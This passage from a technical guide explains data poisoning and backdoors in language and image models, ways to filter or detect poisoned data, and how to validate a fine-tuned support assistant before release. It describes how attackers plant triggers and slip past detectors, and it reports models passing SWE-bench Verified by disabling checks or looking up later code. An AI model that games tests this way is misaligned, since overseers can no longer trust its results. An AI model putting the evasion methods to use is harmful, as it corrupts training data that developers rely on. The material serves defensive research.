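Any of three differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Graf and colleagues used questions and answers, which resemble the sample conversations that also had little effect on Hu and colleagues' finished agents. Graf and colleagues' models were also mostly smaller, and favouring a brand is a different kind of behaviour from running a fixed command. Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great in the largest commercial models, but they are extrapolating from three models with at most 4 billion parameters each. A developer should not assume that a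 larger model is safer, but it is too early to say how quickly the risk grows with size.

### How much poison a filter has to find

The experiments with 100 and 250 documents suggest a rough target for a filter. If an attacker plants N documents and the developer wants no more than 100 to remain, the filter's recall has to be at least:

1 − 100/N

The number of false positives depends mostly on the size of the dataset. A dataset of 260 billion tokens, like the one for the 13-billion-parameter model, would contain 260 million documents if they averaged 1,000 tokens each. Nearly all of them would be clean, so a filter with a false-positive rate of 1% would discard about 2.6 million clean documents.

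| Poisoned documents planted | Recall needed to leave at most 100 | Poisoned documents found | Clean documents flagged for each poisoned one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | 150 | about 17,300 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 900 | about 2,900 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 9,900 | about 260 |
| 500,000 | 99.98% | 499,900 | about 5 |

A filter with 60% recall would be good enough against an attacker who planted only 250 documents. But an attacker who expects a filter can plant more, and the developer doesn't know how many. Real filters are also less predictable than the table implies. Poisoned documents from one attacker often resemble each other, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none.

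People could not check all 2.6 million documents that such a filter flagged, which would take about 43,000 hours at a minute each. Deleting them all is more realistic, since losing 1% of the data is minor compared with what some quality classifiers remove.

The limit of 100 is approximate, because Souly and colleagues tested no amounts between 100 and 250. It also comes from one kind of backdoor, which made models produce gibberish, and is not a safe level for other attacks. In earlier research by Wan and colleagues, which Souly and colleagues cite, 100 poisoned examples during fine-tuning were enough to make a model treat chosen phrases as negative. The internet provider is fine-tuning a model, so it should not treat 100 planted conversations as harmless.

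### Poisoned comments on web pages

An attacker who adds text to websites cannot be sure that it will reach a training dataset. Graf and colleagues estimated how likely poisoned comments on web pages are to reach one, using pages from Common Crawl and the filters from Dolma 3, a later version of the Dolma dataset. They replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages and posted nothing on live websites.

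They estimated the chance at each stage:

- About 3.4% of the pages had comments.
- When a page had comments, the poisoned text survived text extraction in 71.9% of cases.
- Of the pages where it survived, 5.5% passed the remaining filters. Rules about the form of the text removed the most, followed by language checks and a quality classifier.

Multiplying these gives about 0.13%, so an attacker choosing pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset. Most attempts would fail because the page had no comments. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300.

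The filters rejected pages with comments in general and hardly distinguished the poisoned ones. They removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages that reached them, but also 92.8% of the same kind of pages with their original comments. Deduplication made no difference.

The true chance of success may be lower, because the estimate leaves out spam protection that is invisible in the page's code. The estimate also covers only one set of filters. The team found that attackers could not poison the data through advertisements, because Common Crawl stores pages before the advertisements load.

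Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extracting the text, or filtering them separately from the main article. They also tested having a language model rewrite the web text before training, as some developers now do to produce synthetic data. Rewriting removed gibberish and other unnatural poison but preserved about two thirds of the false claims. Rewriting may therefore help against the backdoor in the 72-model experiment but do much less against poison that reads like ordinary prose.

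### Poison Fountain and crawler tarpits

Some people who object to AI companies collecting their work already use tools meant to spoil training data. Poison Fountain is a free service that generates text and code with deliberate errors, which website owners can send to AI companies' crawlers instead of their real pages. Crawler tarpits, such as Nepenthes and Iocaine, trap crawlers in an endless series of generated pages. Their purpose is to waste the crawlers' time, but the pages may also end up in a dataset.

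In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, tested the output of all three tools. They collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain and had three people check a sample of 322 for false facts, misused or nonexistent software functions, and broken logic. They found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code samples and 69.6% of the text samples.

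They then ran the code through the public filters for StarCoder2, a code-writing model. Of the Poison Fountain code, 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of real code from the code-sharing site GitHub. Filtering barely changed the share of defective code, which was 65.2% afterwards. The filters check features such as whether a file has a valid form, and 99.7% of the poisoned code had one. Running the code or checking its use of software libraries would be a better test but would take much more computation.

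The text filters gave more varied results:

| Text | Passed FineWeb filters | Passed C4 filters | Passed DataComp-LM filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

The DataComp-LM filters removed nearly all the genuine text as well as the poison, so their very low pass rates are not evidence that they can recognise poison. Most of the Poison Fountain text they rejected failed a rule requiring most words to contain a letter, and real technical documentation failed that rule even more often. When applied separately, DataComp-LM's quality classifier passed 42.6% of Poison Fountain text but only 11.2% of real English pages from Common Crawl.

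Punctuation also had a large effect. The researchers built their own version of another tarpit and tested different page formats. With a full stop at the end of each paragraph, 91.9% of its meaningless pages passed FineWeb's filters, compared with only 16.4% without the full stops.

The same study tested poisoned examples from three published attacks that other researchers had already shown to affect models. For each set of filters, the share of poisoned examples that passed was within 6.4 percentage points of the share of matching clean examples that passed. This is stronger evidence that ordinary filters miss harmful poison than the Poison Fountain results are. Using a language model to look for errors may not be a simple solution either. Six models judged the Poison Fountain samples by the same criteria as the human reviewers, and their agreement with the reviewers ranged from poor to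 moderate.

Some output from these tools has already reached public datasets. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different generated pages from three websites, all run by the tools' developers: 14 from Poison Fountain, 495 from Nepenthes and 55 from a tarpit built by a blogger. A search of part of FineWeb also found one Nepenthes page from 2025. The search could not have found Poison Fountain pages, because that version of FineWeb ends in June 2025 and the service started in December 2025.

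Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on this output, so they do not show that it has harmed one. The figure of 250 documents is a poor guide here because those documents all taught the same response to the same trigger, whereas Poison Fountain produces different errors each time. A few hundred unrelated mistakes are unlikely to have much effect on a model trained on billions of pages, although a much larger number could make its code or facts less reliable. The StarCoder2 filter test also assumes that somebody uploads the code to a public repository, since StarCoder2's developers took their code from repositories, not web pages.

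The pages are hard to trace by their content because Poison Fountain generates a new one for every request. Zhang and colleagues found the three sites through public announcements that they used these tools, and suggest that developers watch for such announcements. A developer can then exclude those sites regardless of their content, but will miss sites whose owners don't announce that they use the tools.

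### Nightshade and image models

Artists can use a tool called Nightshade to alter their pictures before putting them online. The changes are meant to make an image model trained on the pictures produce the wrong thing for a particular prompt. According to research that Zhang and colleagues cite, fewer than 100 altered images can corrupt the output for a prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the five days after its release in January 2024, but this figure does not measure how many altered pictures have reached training datasets.

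Later studies suggest that developers can often overcome protections of this kind. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which developers weakened such protections by adapting their training methods, and other work in which simple processing, such as enlarging the images, was enough to overcome them. Developers of image models could add such processing to their sanitisation. To test it against Nightshade, they would have to alter some images with the tool, process them and train a small model on the result.

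## Using purpose-built detectors to find poisoned examples

Because ordinary filters hardly distinguish poisoned text from clean text, researchers have built detectors that look specifically for signs of poisoning. They have tested the text detectors described here mostly on fine-tuning datasets of a few thousand examples. Those datasets are much closer in size to the internet provider's 200,000 conversations than to a web crawl, where a detector would also need to produce very few false positives.

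### What each kind of detector looks for

An outlier detector scores each example by how unusual it is and flags the highest-scoring ones. For text, the score is often perplexity, which usually rises if an attacker inserts a rare string of characters as a trigger. ONION, a method from 2021, removes each word in turn and checks how far the perplexity falls. A small public language model is enough to calculate the scores.

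ONION assumes that the trigger is an odd word. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such fixed triggers from conceptual ones, such as a topic or a sentence structure. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the trigger was a Biblical writing style. With ONION in place, the attack still succeeded more than 92% of the time on each of the four datasets.

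To use a clustering method, the developer runs each example through a model and records the activations, which are the numbers the model calculates at an internal layer. A clustering program then groups examples with similar activations, and the developer investigates any small, separate group. This works if the poisoned examples resemble each other more than they resemble clean ones, and if there are enough of them to form a group but not a majority.

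Spectral signatures, a method that Tran, Li and Madry published in 2018, uses activations without dividing them into groups. Let hᵢ be the activations for example i, and μ the average for all examples. The program finds the direction v in which the activations vary most and gives each example the score:

sᵢ = ((hᵢ − μ) · v)²

The developer removes the examples with the highest scores, on the assumption that a shared trigger shifts the activations of all the poisoned examples in the same direction. Shifting a share ε of the examples by a distance d adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance in that direction. If this increase is large enough, v will point the same way as the shift and the poisoned examples will have extreme scores.

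The method therefore works less well when there is little poison. Many experiments use data that is 10% poisoned, so ε(1 − ε) is 0.09. For 250 planted conversations among 200,000, ε(1 − ε) is about 0.00125, and the shift would have to be about 8.5 times as large to add the same variance.

Gradient-based detectors measure how training on each example would adjust the model's weights. This method depends on a backdoor requiring a different kind of adjustment from the ordinary task. Language-model reviewers read each example and judge whether it is suitable for training, which depends on poisoned examples having flaws that a careful reader could find. A reader may not be able to find any in what Fendley and colleagues call a clean-label attack, where a human would consider every poisoned example correctly labelled.

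| Method | What it assumes about poisoned examples | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier and perplexity scores | They look less natural than clean ones | The text and a small language model |
| Clustering of activations | They form a separate group of moderate size | The weights of a model, sometimes one trained on the suspect data |
| Spectral signatures | They share a shift large enough to dominate the variance | The same |
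| Gradient-based scores | They change the weights in an unusual way | The weights, and computation for a training step on each example |
| Language-model reviewers | A reader could see that something is wrong | The text and a capable language model |

### GradSentry on fine-tuning data

GradSentry is a gradient-based detector from May 2026. For each example, it calculates the gradient for the model's final layer, which turns the internal activations into a score for every possible next token. This gradient is a large table of numbers, and the program keeps an eighth of the rows and an eighth of the columns to save time. It then breaks the table down into separate directions of change and measures the strengths, σ₁ to σ₁₆, of the 16 strongest. Dividing each strength by their total gives shares p₁ to p₁₆, and the example's score is their normalised entropy:

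H = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16

The score is close to 0 if one direction accounts for nearly all the change and equals 1 if all 16 are equally strong. With four directions, shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% would give a score of 0.12, and shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would give 0.92. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples had higher scores. They think this is because training on a poisoned example has to create a new link between trigger and response while preserving the model's normal behaviour.

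To set the threshold, the program plots how many examples have each score and looks for two peaks, one for clean examples and one for poisoned ones. It removes every example whose score is above the lowest point between the peaks. If there are no clear peaks, it uses a threshold of 0.7.

The researchers tested four kinds of trigger on four question-answering datasets, with 10% of the examples poisoned. They compared GradSentry with two clustering methods, CUBE, which uses activations, and GraCeFul, which uses gradients. They also ran all three on datasets with no poison at all:

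| Detector | Lowest recall in 16 tests | Clean data kept when there was no poison, average | Clean data kept, worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 98.2% | 73.4% | 56.8% |
| GraCeFul | 88.5% | 79.4% | 52.5% |
| GradSentry | 100% | 97.2% | 89.4% |

Filtering with GradSentry cut the backdoor's success rate in triggered tests from 50–99.5% to zero. GradSentry's recall stayed at 100% as the researchers varied the poisoned share of the data from 1% to 90%.

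The results on clean data matter because developers usually don't know whether their data is poisoned. A clustering program tends to find groups even in data that nobody has poisoned, and GraCeFul discarded nearly half the examples in one clean dataset.

The perfect recall is less general than it looks, because all 16 tests used the same planted output, a sentence fragment telling the user to click on a malicious link. The fragment followed the genuine answer, so the poisoned answers were longer than the clean ones. The gradient is a sum with one term for each token that training scores, so a very short answer cannot spread its effect over many directions. GradSentry may therefore have been partly detecting longer answers. If so, it would do worse with planted answers of normal length, and it might flag many of the internet provider's longer, genuine replies.

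The provider's case also differs in the amount of poison, since the smallest share tested, 1%, would be 2,000 of its conversations. GradSentry scores each example separately, so a small share need not make the scores less accurate. However, there may be too few poisoned examples to form a second peak. The program would then use the threshold of 0.7, although the best threshold ranged from about 0.70 to more than 0.80 across models.

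### TraceGuard on images with captions

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a detector for datasets of images and text. The detector is based on the idea that a small group of poisoned examples can change a model only if they reinforce each other. An attacker can make each picture and caption look plausible, but the examples must still have something in common.

The detector uses a public model to represent each image and caption as a list of numbers. For each example, it finds the ten most similar images and checks whether their captions resemble the example's caption. It then finds the ten most similar captions and checks whether their images resemble the example's image. It also measures how often short phrases recur in the dataset, and whether removing a phrase makes a caption fit its neighbours better. If an attacker captioned pictures of many different objects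 with the same brand name, for instance, those examples would have similar captions but dissimilar pictures.

This produces six measurements, which the program combines into five rankings. It looks for examples in the top 10% of several rankings at once and chooses a cut-off where that agreement weakens. Finally, it identifies phrases that the suspicious examples share and uses them to find more such examples and to drop clean ones it included by mistake. The developer doesn't have to train a model or know how much of the data is poisoned.

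TraceGuard found at least 90% of the poisoned examples in each of 19 poisoned datasets, and 98.4% on average. It also removed 5.4% of clean examples on average, and 16.2% in the worst case. VDC, which uses an existing vision-language model to look for mismatches between pictures and text, had the next-best average recall, 46.9%, and removed 23% of the clean data.

High recall did not always stop the attack. In one case, TraceGuard found 91% of the poisoned examples, but the remaining 9% were enough for the attack to succeed 94.0% of the time after filtering, compared with 93.1% before. In a separate test of the same attack, removing only the examples TraceGuard had found left a success rate of 79%, while removing all the poisoned examples reduced it to 1.6%.

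TraceGuard also works only when a fairly large share of the data is poisoned. Li and colleagues found that it missed the poison at all four of the rates below 5% that they tested. On datasets with no poison, it removed 5% to 10% of the examples if they came from a single source and 20% if they came from several. On a mixed web dataset with a few hundred poisoned images, it would probably discard a fifth of the data and leave the poison in place.

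### Poison that looks cleaner than clean data

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) stud
ies poison in datasets that promise to raise a model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Developers often train on such datasets. The researchers poisoned 2% to 10% of the data. In all 30 combinations of task, model and type of attack, the trained model scored higher on the benchmark and also had the backdoor, which worked in 82% to 100% of triggered tests. A developer who judged this data by its effect on scores would have kept it.

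They then tried a perplexity filter, with a threshold that flagged at most 5% of clean examples. It caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in a set of multiple-choice questions and none in two other datasets. Flagging 5% of examples at random would have caught more. The filter failed because it flagged examples with high perplexity, and the poisoned examples had lower perplexity than the clean ones. In a set of tweets, the median perplexity was 59 for poisoned examples and 233 for clean ones. The trigger in that set was any mention of AI, so the attack needed no strange characters.

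Another filter looked for examples that a model still predicted badly after two rounds of training on the poisoned data. It failed for the same reason: the model had learned the poisoned answers more easily than the clean ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that filtering out the examples the model predicts well might help instead. On their data, this would have separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly, but a developer doesn't know in advance whether the poisoned examples will be the ones predicted well or badly. Models also normally predict some valuable text well, such as a support team's standard replies, so this filter could remove it.

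Having a language model paraphrase the examples removed all rare tokens and almost all invisible characters, but the AI-topic trigger remained in at least 99.6% of examples, and a trigger based on the format of the answer options remained in all of them. Models trained on paraphrased examples with either of the last two triggers still showed the planted behaviour in more than 99% of tests.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied poison that looks like an ordinary contribution. They added 100 poisoned examples to 5,040 genuine mathematics questions and answers, aiming to make the trained model reveal other contributors' questions. In one model, the share of these questions they could extract almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.4%.

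The researchers tested three anomaly detectors, applying each to the questions, the answers and both together. Five of the nine settings found no poison. The best, which looked only at the answers, found 39% of it. Most of the other settings performed close to chance. About 2% of the data was poisoned, so choosing examples at random would give a precision of about 2%, and two settings did no better. A language model that judged each example for relevance, safety and privacy found 4% of the poison, with a precision of 1.7%.

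The filters were tested against an attacker who wrote both the questions and the answers, but the internet provider's customers write only their own side of a conversation. In a version of the experiment where the attacker controlled only the questions and a chatbot answered them, the share extracted from the same model was 3.5%. This is less than half the share extracted when the attacker wrote both, but still more than without poisoning.

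### What a filter can guarantee

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked how much damage any attacker could do if the defender removes outliers before training. Suppose the attacker adds poisoned examples equal to a share ε of the clean dataset. Each of them has to fall within F, the set of examples that the filter lets through. If L(θ) is the average loss (a measure of error) of a model θ on the clean data, and ℓ(θ, z) is its loss on one example z, then the training loss that the attacker can cause is at most:

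U = min over θ of [ L(θ) + ε × max over z in F of ℓ(θ, z) ]

The second term is the most harm that examples can cause if they all have to pass the filter. A stricter filter makes F smaller and so reduces U, and the calculation doesn't require knowing the attack. This limits errors on new data only if the training and test data are similar and the filter doesn't change the clean data much.

For a program that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens, the researchers calculated an upper bound of 7% on the error, assuming an ideal filter set using only clean data. When they instead set the filter using the data under inspection, 30% of which was poisoned, an attacker could shift what counted as normal and raise the error to 40%. GradSentry and TraceGuard also choose their thresholds from data that may be poisoned. Neither has a comparable bound, because the calculation applies to much simpler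 models than those that generate text or images.

Related methods can guarantee that if a single example has a large effect on the model, the filter will identify it as an outlier, according to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020). This guarantee is less reassuring for generative models, where a backdoor can come from 250 documents that each have a small effect.

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed poisoned examples to pass particular filters, for instance by placing them close together so that none looked isolated. These attacks often needed only a small share of poisoned data. The researchers also warn that a filter based on a trusted set of examples assumed to be clean is especially vulnerable if somebody has poisoned that set.

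Researchers usually measure recall on attacks that were not designed to evade the new detector. A real attacker can read about the detector first and, if the code is public, run it on their own examples and submit only those that pass. The relevant figure is therefore the detector's recall against the attack that best evades it while still poisoning the model.

Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard against an attacker with full knowledge of how it works. For one attack, varying the wording reduced recall from 100% to 13% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. For another, changing both images and text reduced recall to 1%, but it also weakened the attack, whose success rate without any filter fell from 87% to 8%. A detector can therefore be useful even when an attacker can evade it, if evasion makes the attack much less effective.

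Zhao and colleagues tried a similar test in which the attacker diluted the poison with ordinary sentences and more of the genuine answer. GradSentry still found all the poisoned examples. But the attacker did not directly search for examples with low scores, a stronger test that the researchers leave to future work.

### Data with no visibly bad item

Every detector described so far looks for examples that differ from the rest, but some harmful training data contains nothing a reader would call poisoned. In a 2025 study by Cloud and colleagues, a "teacher" model with a preference, such as a liking for owls, generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student acquired the same preference, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning.

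The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model, with the same pretrained weights. When they do, training the student to imitate the teacher's output on any subject tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's. The signal is in small statistical patterns that have no meaning to a human reader or an unrelated model, so a language model used to review a list of numbers would detect nothing wrong.

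Emergent misalignment is a different problem. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, for example by giving harmful advice. The same code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security lesson. A security scanner could have found the flaws, but it would have treated both datasets alike, and neither contained any reference to the wider bad behaviour.

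The internet provider's data could contain a similar pattern. Suppose one sales team regularly hid cancellation fees from customers. Each conversation would be genuine, and many would look polite and competent, but a model trained on them might learn that misleading customers is acceptable in general.

Attackers could also poison a model by removing data. Fendley and colleagues point out that researchers have hardly studied poisoning by deletion. If somebody deleted every conversation in which staff refused an improper refund, a detector that scores the remaining examples would have no bad one to find. A signed record of the original dataset would at least reveal that conversations were missing.

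### Choosing detectors for the support conversations

The internet provider can run two checks without a model. It should start by comparing the conversations with its own records. If a staff reply promises a refund or a free month, the billing system should show one. An attacker who can only write to the support team cannot change those records, however natural the planted conversation looks. The provider can then group the conversations by customer account and search for unusual phrases that recur in a few accounts and appear alongside unusual staff decisions.

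GradSentry is a reasonable next step because the provider has the downloaded model's weights. Zhao and colleagues report a speed of 20 to 50 milliseconds per example for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, 200,000 examples would take between one and three hours, though long conversations would take longer than the short questions in their tests. If none of the data were poisoned, GradSentry would flag about 5,700 conversations at its average false-positive rate and about 21,300 at the rate for the worst dataset.

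Reading 5,700 conversations would take about 95 hours at a minute each. The provider could instead read a few hundred, look for common features, and delete the rest only if they are spread across different kinds of complaint. A harmless-looking sample is a poor reason to keep them all, because poisoned conversations may be well written and deleting all the flagged ones would remove less than 3% of the data.

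Perplexity scores are worth calculating because they need little computation, but the provider should check both the lowest and highest scores. The bottom and top 1% would total 4,000 conversations. Many of the low-scoring ones will be standard replies, so the provider should remove repeated text first.

Asking a language-model reviewer a specific question will probably be more useful than asking it whether a conversation is suspicious. The provider could give it the company's refund policy and ask whether the staff member followed the policy. This could also find the sales team that hid its fees.

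Before relying on any of these detectors, the provider should test them on a separate copy of the data with several kinds of planted examples, such as ones that use an odd phrase, an ordinary topic or a particular writing style. It should record recall separately for each kind. If a detector finds 95 of 100 examples with an odd phrase but only 10 of 100 with an ordinary topic, the average of about 53% is far from both results, and an informed attacker would use the topic. Someone who knows the detectors' settings should write some of the examples and try to evade detection.

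If the provider uses another model to rewrite or generate conversations, it should choose one with a different base model from the assistant's. This is a simple precaution against subliminal learning if the publishers of both disclose the models' lineage.

TraceGuard is a poor substitute for a trustworthy source of router photographs. In tests, it missed the poison when less than 5% of the data was poisoned, and a few hundred planted pictures in a large public dataset would be far below that rate. The provider would do better to photograph the routers itself, since it supplies only a limited number of router models.

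## Designing the validation of a model before release

Some planted conversations and some customers' details will probably remain after the checks on the data, so the internet provider has to test the fine-tuned model before putting it on its website. It needs to set the standard for release before running the tests, because people who have seen the results can easily settle on a standard that the model happens to meet.

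1. State the intended use.
2. Fix the release criteria, which are the results the model must reach.
3. Set aside held-out data that nobody uses for training.
4. Assemble the exact system that customers will use.
5. Test its ability, and look for regressions, which are tasks that an earlier version did better.
6. Test its safety behaviour, including whether it has a backdoor or leaks training data.
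7. Run red teaming, with people or other models as the attackers.
8. Have somebody who did not build the system review the evidence.
9. Decide whether to release it.
10. Repeat the tests after any change to the data, the weights or the rest of the system.

### Intended use and release criteria

The provider might write that its assistant answers questions in English about faults, bills and house moves, for customers who have logged in. It can look up the customer's own account and book an engineer, but only staff can grant refunds. The provider can draw a test from each part of this statement. If it later opens the assistant to business customers, it will need new tests.

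The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the EU, recommends defining precisely what each test measures. "Helpful" is too vague to score. "Gives the same next step as the company's fault guide" is something two people can check and usually agree on. The guide also suggests using averages to judge typical performance and worst cases to judge risk. The provider's criteria might look like this:

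| What the tests measure | Number of tests | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to customers' questions | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Loss of ability compared with the downloaded model | The same 1,000 | Plausibly no more than 3 percentage points |
| Refusals of ordinary requests | 500 | No more than 2% |
| Promises of refunds or free months | 3,000 | None |
| Another customer's details in an answer | 3,000 | None |

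In research, writing down the plan before collecting data is called preregistration. The International Network describes it as approving the experiments and a draft of the report before testers begin setting up the model. The plan should also cover near misses, such as 89.6% of answers being correct when the threshold is 90%, because a team close to launch will be tempted to round up if it has no rule.

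### Held-out data

The provider has to set aside its test conversations before fine-tuning. If it chose them at random, some of the thirty messages about one customer's house move would go into the training data and others into the test, and the model could answer those test messages from memory. Keeping each customer's conversations entirely in one set or the other avoids this. Taking the test conversations from the most recent months also shows how well the model handles new products and faults. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is for banks, includes such "out-of-time" testing among its examples.

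Held-out conversations may be poisoned too. If an attacker planted exchanges in which staff cancel a bill, some could end up in the test set. A grader that compared the assistant's answers with the staff's replies would then mark the planted answer as correct. The expected answers should therefore come from the company's policies.

Testers also need separate data for adjusting the system, for example when they try different instructions. The International Network recommends three non-overlapping sets: two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and 20–30% for measuring the final result. It calls tuning on the final set one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a company with plenty of data can make the final set larger.

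Suppose the provider tests 20 versions of its instructions on 100 questions each, and every version has a true accuracy of 90%. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will score about 95% on average, by luck. Testing that version on new questions would give an estimate of about 90%.

### Testing the exact system

Customers will use a system that includes more than the fine-tuned weights. The provider adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) and connects the model to its account and booking software. It may also compress the model by quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with 7 billion parameters from about 14 gigabytes to 3.5.

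Compression, software bugs and a wrongly configured conversation format can all change a model's behaviour and degrade it in ways that are hard to see in an average score. Good results for the uncompressed weights therefore don't show that the compressed assistant is safe. The International Network warns that different hosting companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. One check is to run the downloaded model on a few public benchmarks and investigate any large difference from the publisher's scores.

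If the provider uses filters to block bad answers, it should test with them on to see what customers will see, and with them off to find out how much depends on the filters. Testers should also ask each question several times, because the same question can produce different answers even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove random choice.

Tests of the booking tool should use a copy of the booking system so that they don't send engineers to real homes. The provider should keep every test input and output, along with the settings, the system prompt and a hash of the tested weights. On launch day, it can compare that hash with the hash of the weights in use.

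### Ability, safety behaviour and red teaming

To look for regressions, the provider asks the downloaded model and the fine-tuned one the same 1,000 questions. Suppose fine-tuning fixes 24 wrong answers but spoils 36 right ones, a net loss of 12 answers, or 1.2 percentage points. Only the 60 changed answers affect the comparison, and chance alone would make the net loss vary by about 2 × √60, or 15 answers, in either direction. The true loss could therefore plausibly be from zero to 2.7 points, which meets the criterion. Somebody should still read the 36 spoiled answers, because the average would hide a specific fault, such as 20 of them concerning cancelled engineer visits.

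Public benchmarks are less useful for comparing models once they are saturated, meaning that the best models all score too highly to be told apart. Questions that are far too hard also make it difficult to distinguish between models.

Safety tests need requests that the assistant should refuse and similar ones that it should answer. A test set that includes "Tell me my neighbour's account number" should also include "Tell me my account number". A model that refused both would get a perfect score for protecting other people's data but would fail customers who asked for their own.

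In red teaming, testers look for failures that nobody thought to write a test for. They might claim to be staff, change their story halfway through or complain for twenty messages. If they obtain a forbidden refund in 5 of 400 attempts, the 1.25% rate doesn't estimate how often customers will get one, because testers deliberately try to cause failures. The provider can still add each of the five conversations to its regular tests, along with several new variations, since a fix may work only for the original wording.

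### What 3,000 clean tests support

Suppose the assistant promises a refund in a share p of conversations. The chance of seeing no such promise in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 3,000 clean tests, the provider can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 0.1%. If the assistant handles 20,000 conversations a month, that could still mean up to 20 forbidden promises a month. To support a claim that the rate is under 0.01%, the provider would need 30,000 clean tests.

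The limit rises quickly if any test fails:

| Failures seen | Upper limit with 3,000 tests | Tests needed to support "under 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | about 4,750 |
| 2 | 0.21% | about 6,300 |
| 5 | 0.35% | about 10,500 |

The calculation requires independent tests. If the provider writes 300 questions and words each one in ten ways, the ten versions may nearly always pass or fail together. The 3,000 tests then provide little more evidence than 300 would, and the limit is close to 1%. Asking the same question ten times has the same problem.

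The limit also applies only to inputs like those tested. If 60 of the 3,000 conversations concern house moves, the limit for house moves alone is 5%. The tests also don't cover a planted phrase that appears in none of them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on similar questions outside the benchmark. It used results from 22 language models on three benchmarks to show how a statistical model can measure the uncertainty in each kind of accuracy.

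### When the grader makes mistakes

People cannot easily read thousands of answers for every new version, so developers often have another language model grade them. The International Network recommends checking such a grader against human judgements on a representative sample. That sample may contain no rare failures, so the provider should also test the grader on some bad answers it has written itself.

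Suppose it writes 50 answers that promise a refund, and the grader catches 40. A real failure then has only an 80% chance of being noticed, and the upper limit after 3,000 apparently clean tests is:

3 / (0.8 × 3,000) = 0.125%

The provider would need 3,750 tests to support "under 0.1%". Even this is optimistic, because 50 answers give only a rough estimate of the grader's recall. If the true recall is 67%, which is plausible, the limit is 0.15%.

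A grader can also raise false alarms. One that wrongly flags 1% of good answers would flag about 30 of the 3,000. If nobody checked the flagged answers, the provider would reject a model that had made no forbidden promises.

For common failures, the provider can correct the count. If the grader catches a share r of wrong answers and wrongly flags a share f of right ones, and it flags a share q of all answers, the true share of wrong answers is:

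p = (q − f) / (r − f)

If the grader flags 120 of the 1,000 answers to customers' questions, the model appears to be 88% accurate and to fail the criterion. With r = 80% and f = 5%, the corrected share of wrong answers is 9.3%, so the model passes with 90.7% accuracy. But if f is really 3%, accuracy is only 88.3% and the model fails. A few dozen human judgements can't distinguish 3% from 5%, so the provider would need many more before relying on the correction.

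Graders that follow fixed rules can be wrong too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each with automatic tests that check whether a model has fixed a fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 tries. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests rejected correct solutions over details of the code, such as the name of a function that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

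The audit covered problems that models often fail, where flaws are most likely, so the 59.4% flaw rate can't be extended to the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI included it.

Models can also exploit a grader. In its own evaluation logs, NIST found that at least 0.2% of successes on SWE-bench Verified came from disabling the checks that a solution had to pass, and at least another 0.1% from looking up later versions of the code. These shares are small, but they could matter for a criterion that allows no failures. Publishing records of test runs helps others find such problems. According to NIST, published SWE-bench records let people reassess earlier results after someone found that models could look up solutions in the code's history. Evaluators can publish records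 for some tasks and keep the rest as held-out data.

The internet provider can avoid some grader error by using its own software records. For example, it can check the booking log to see whether the assistant booked an engineer for the right account, instead of asking a language model to judge.

### Test contamination

Test contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It raises scores without making the model better at new problems. SWE-bench Verified is especially prone to contamination because its problems come from public code that many developers use for training.

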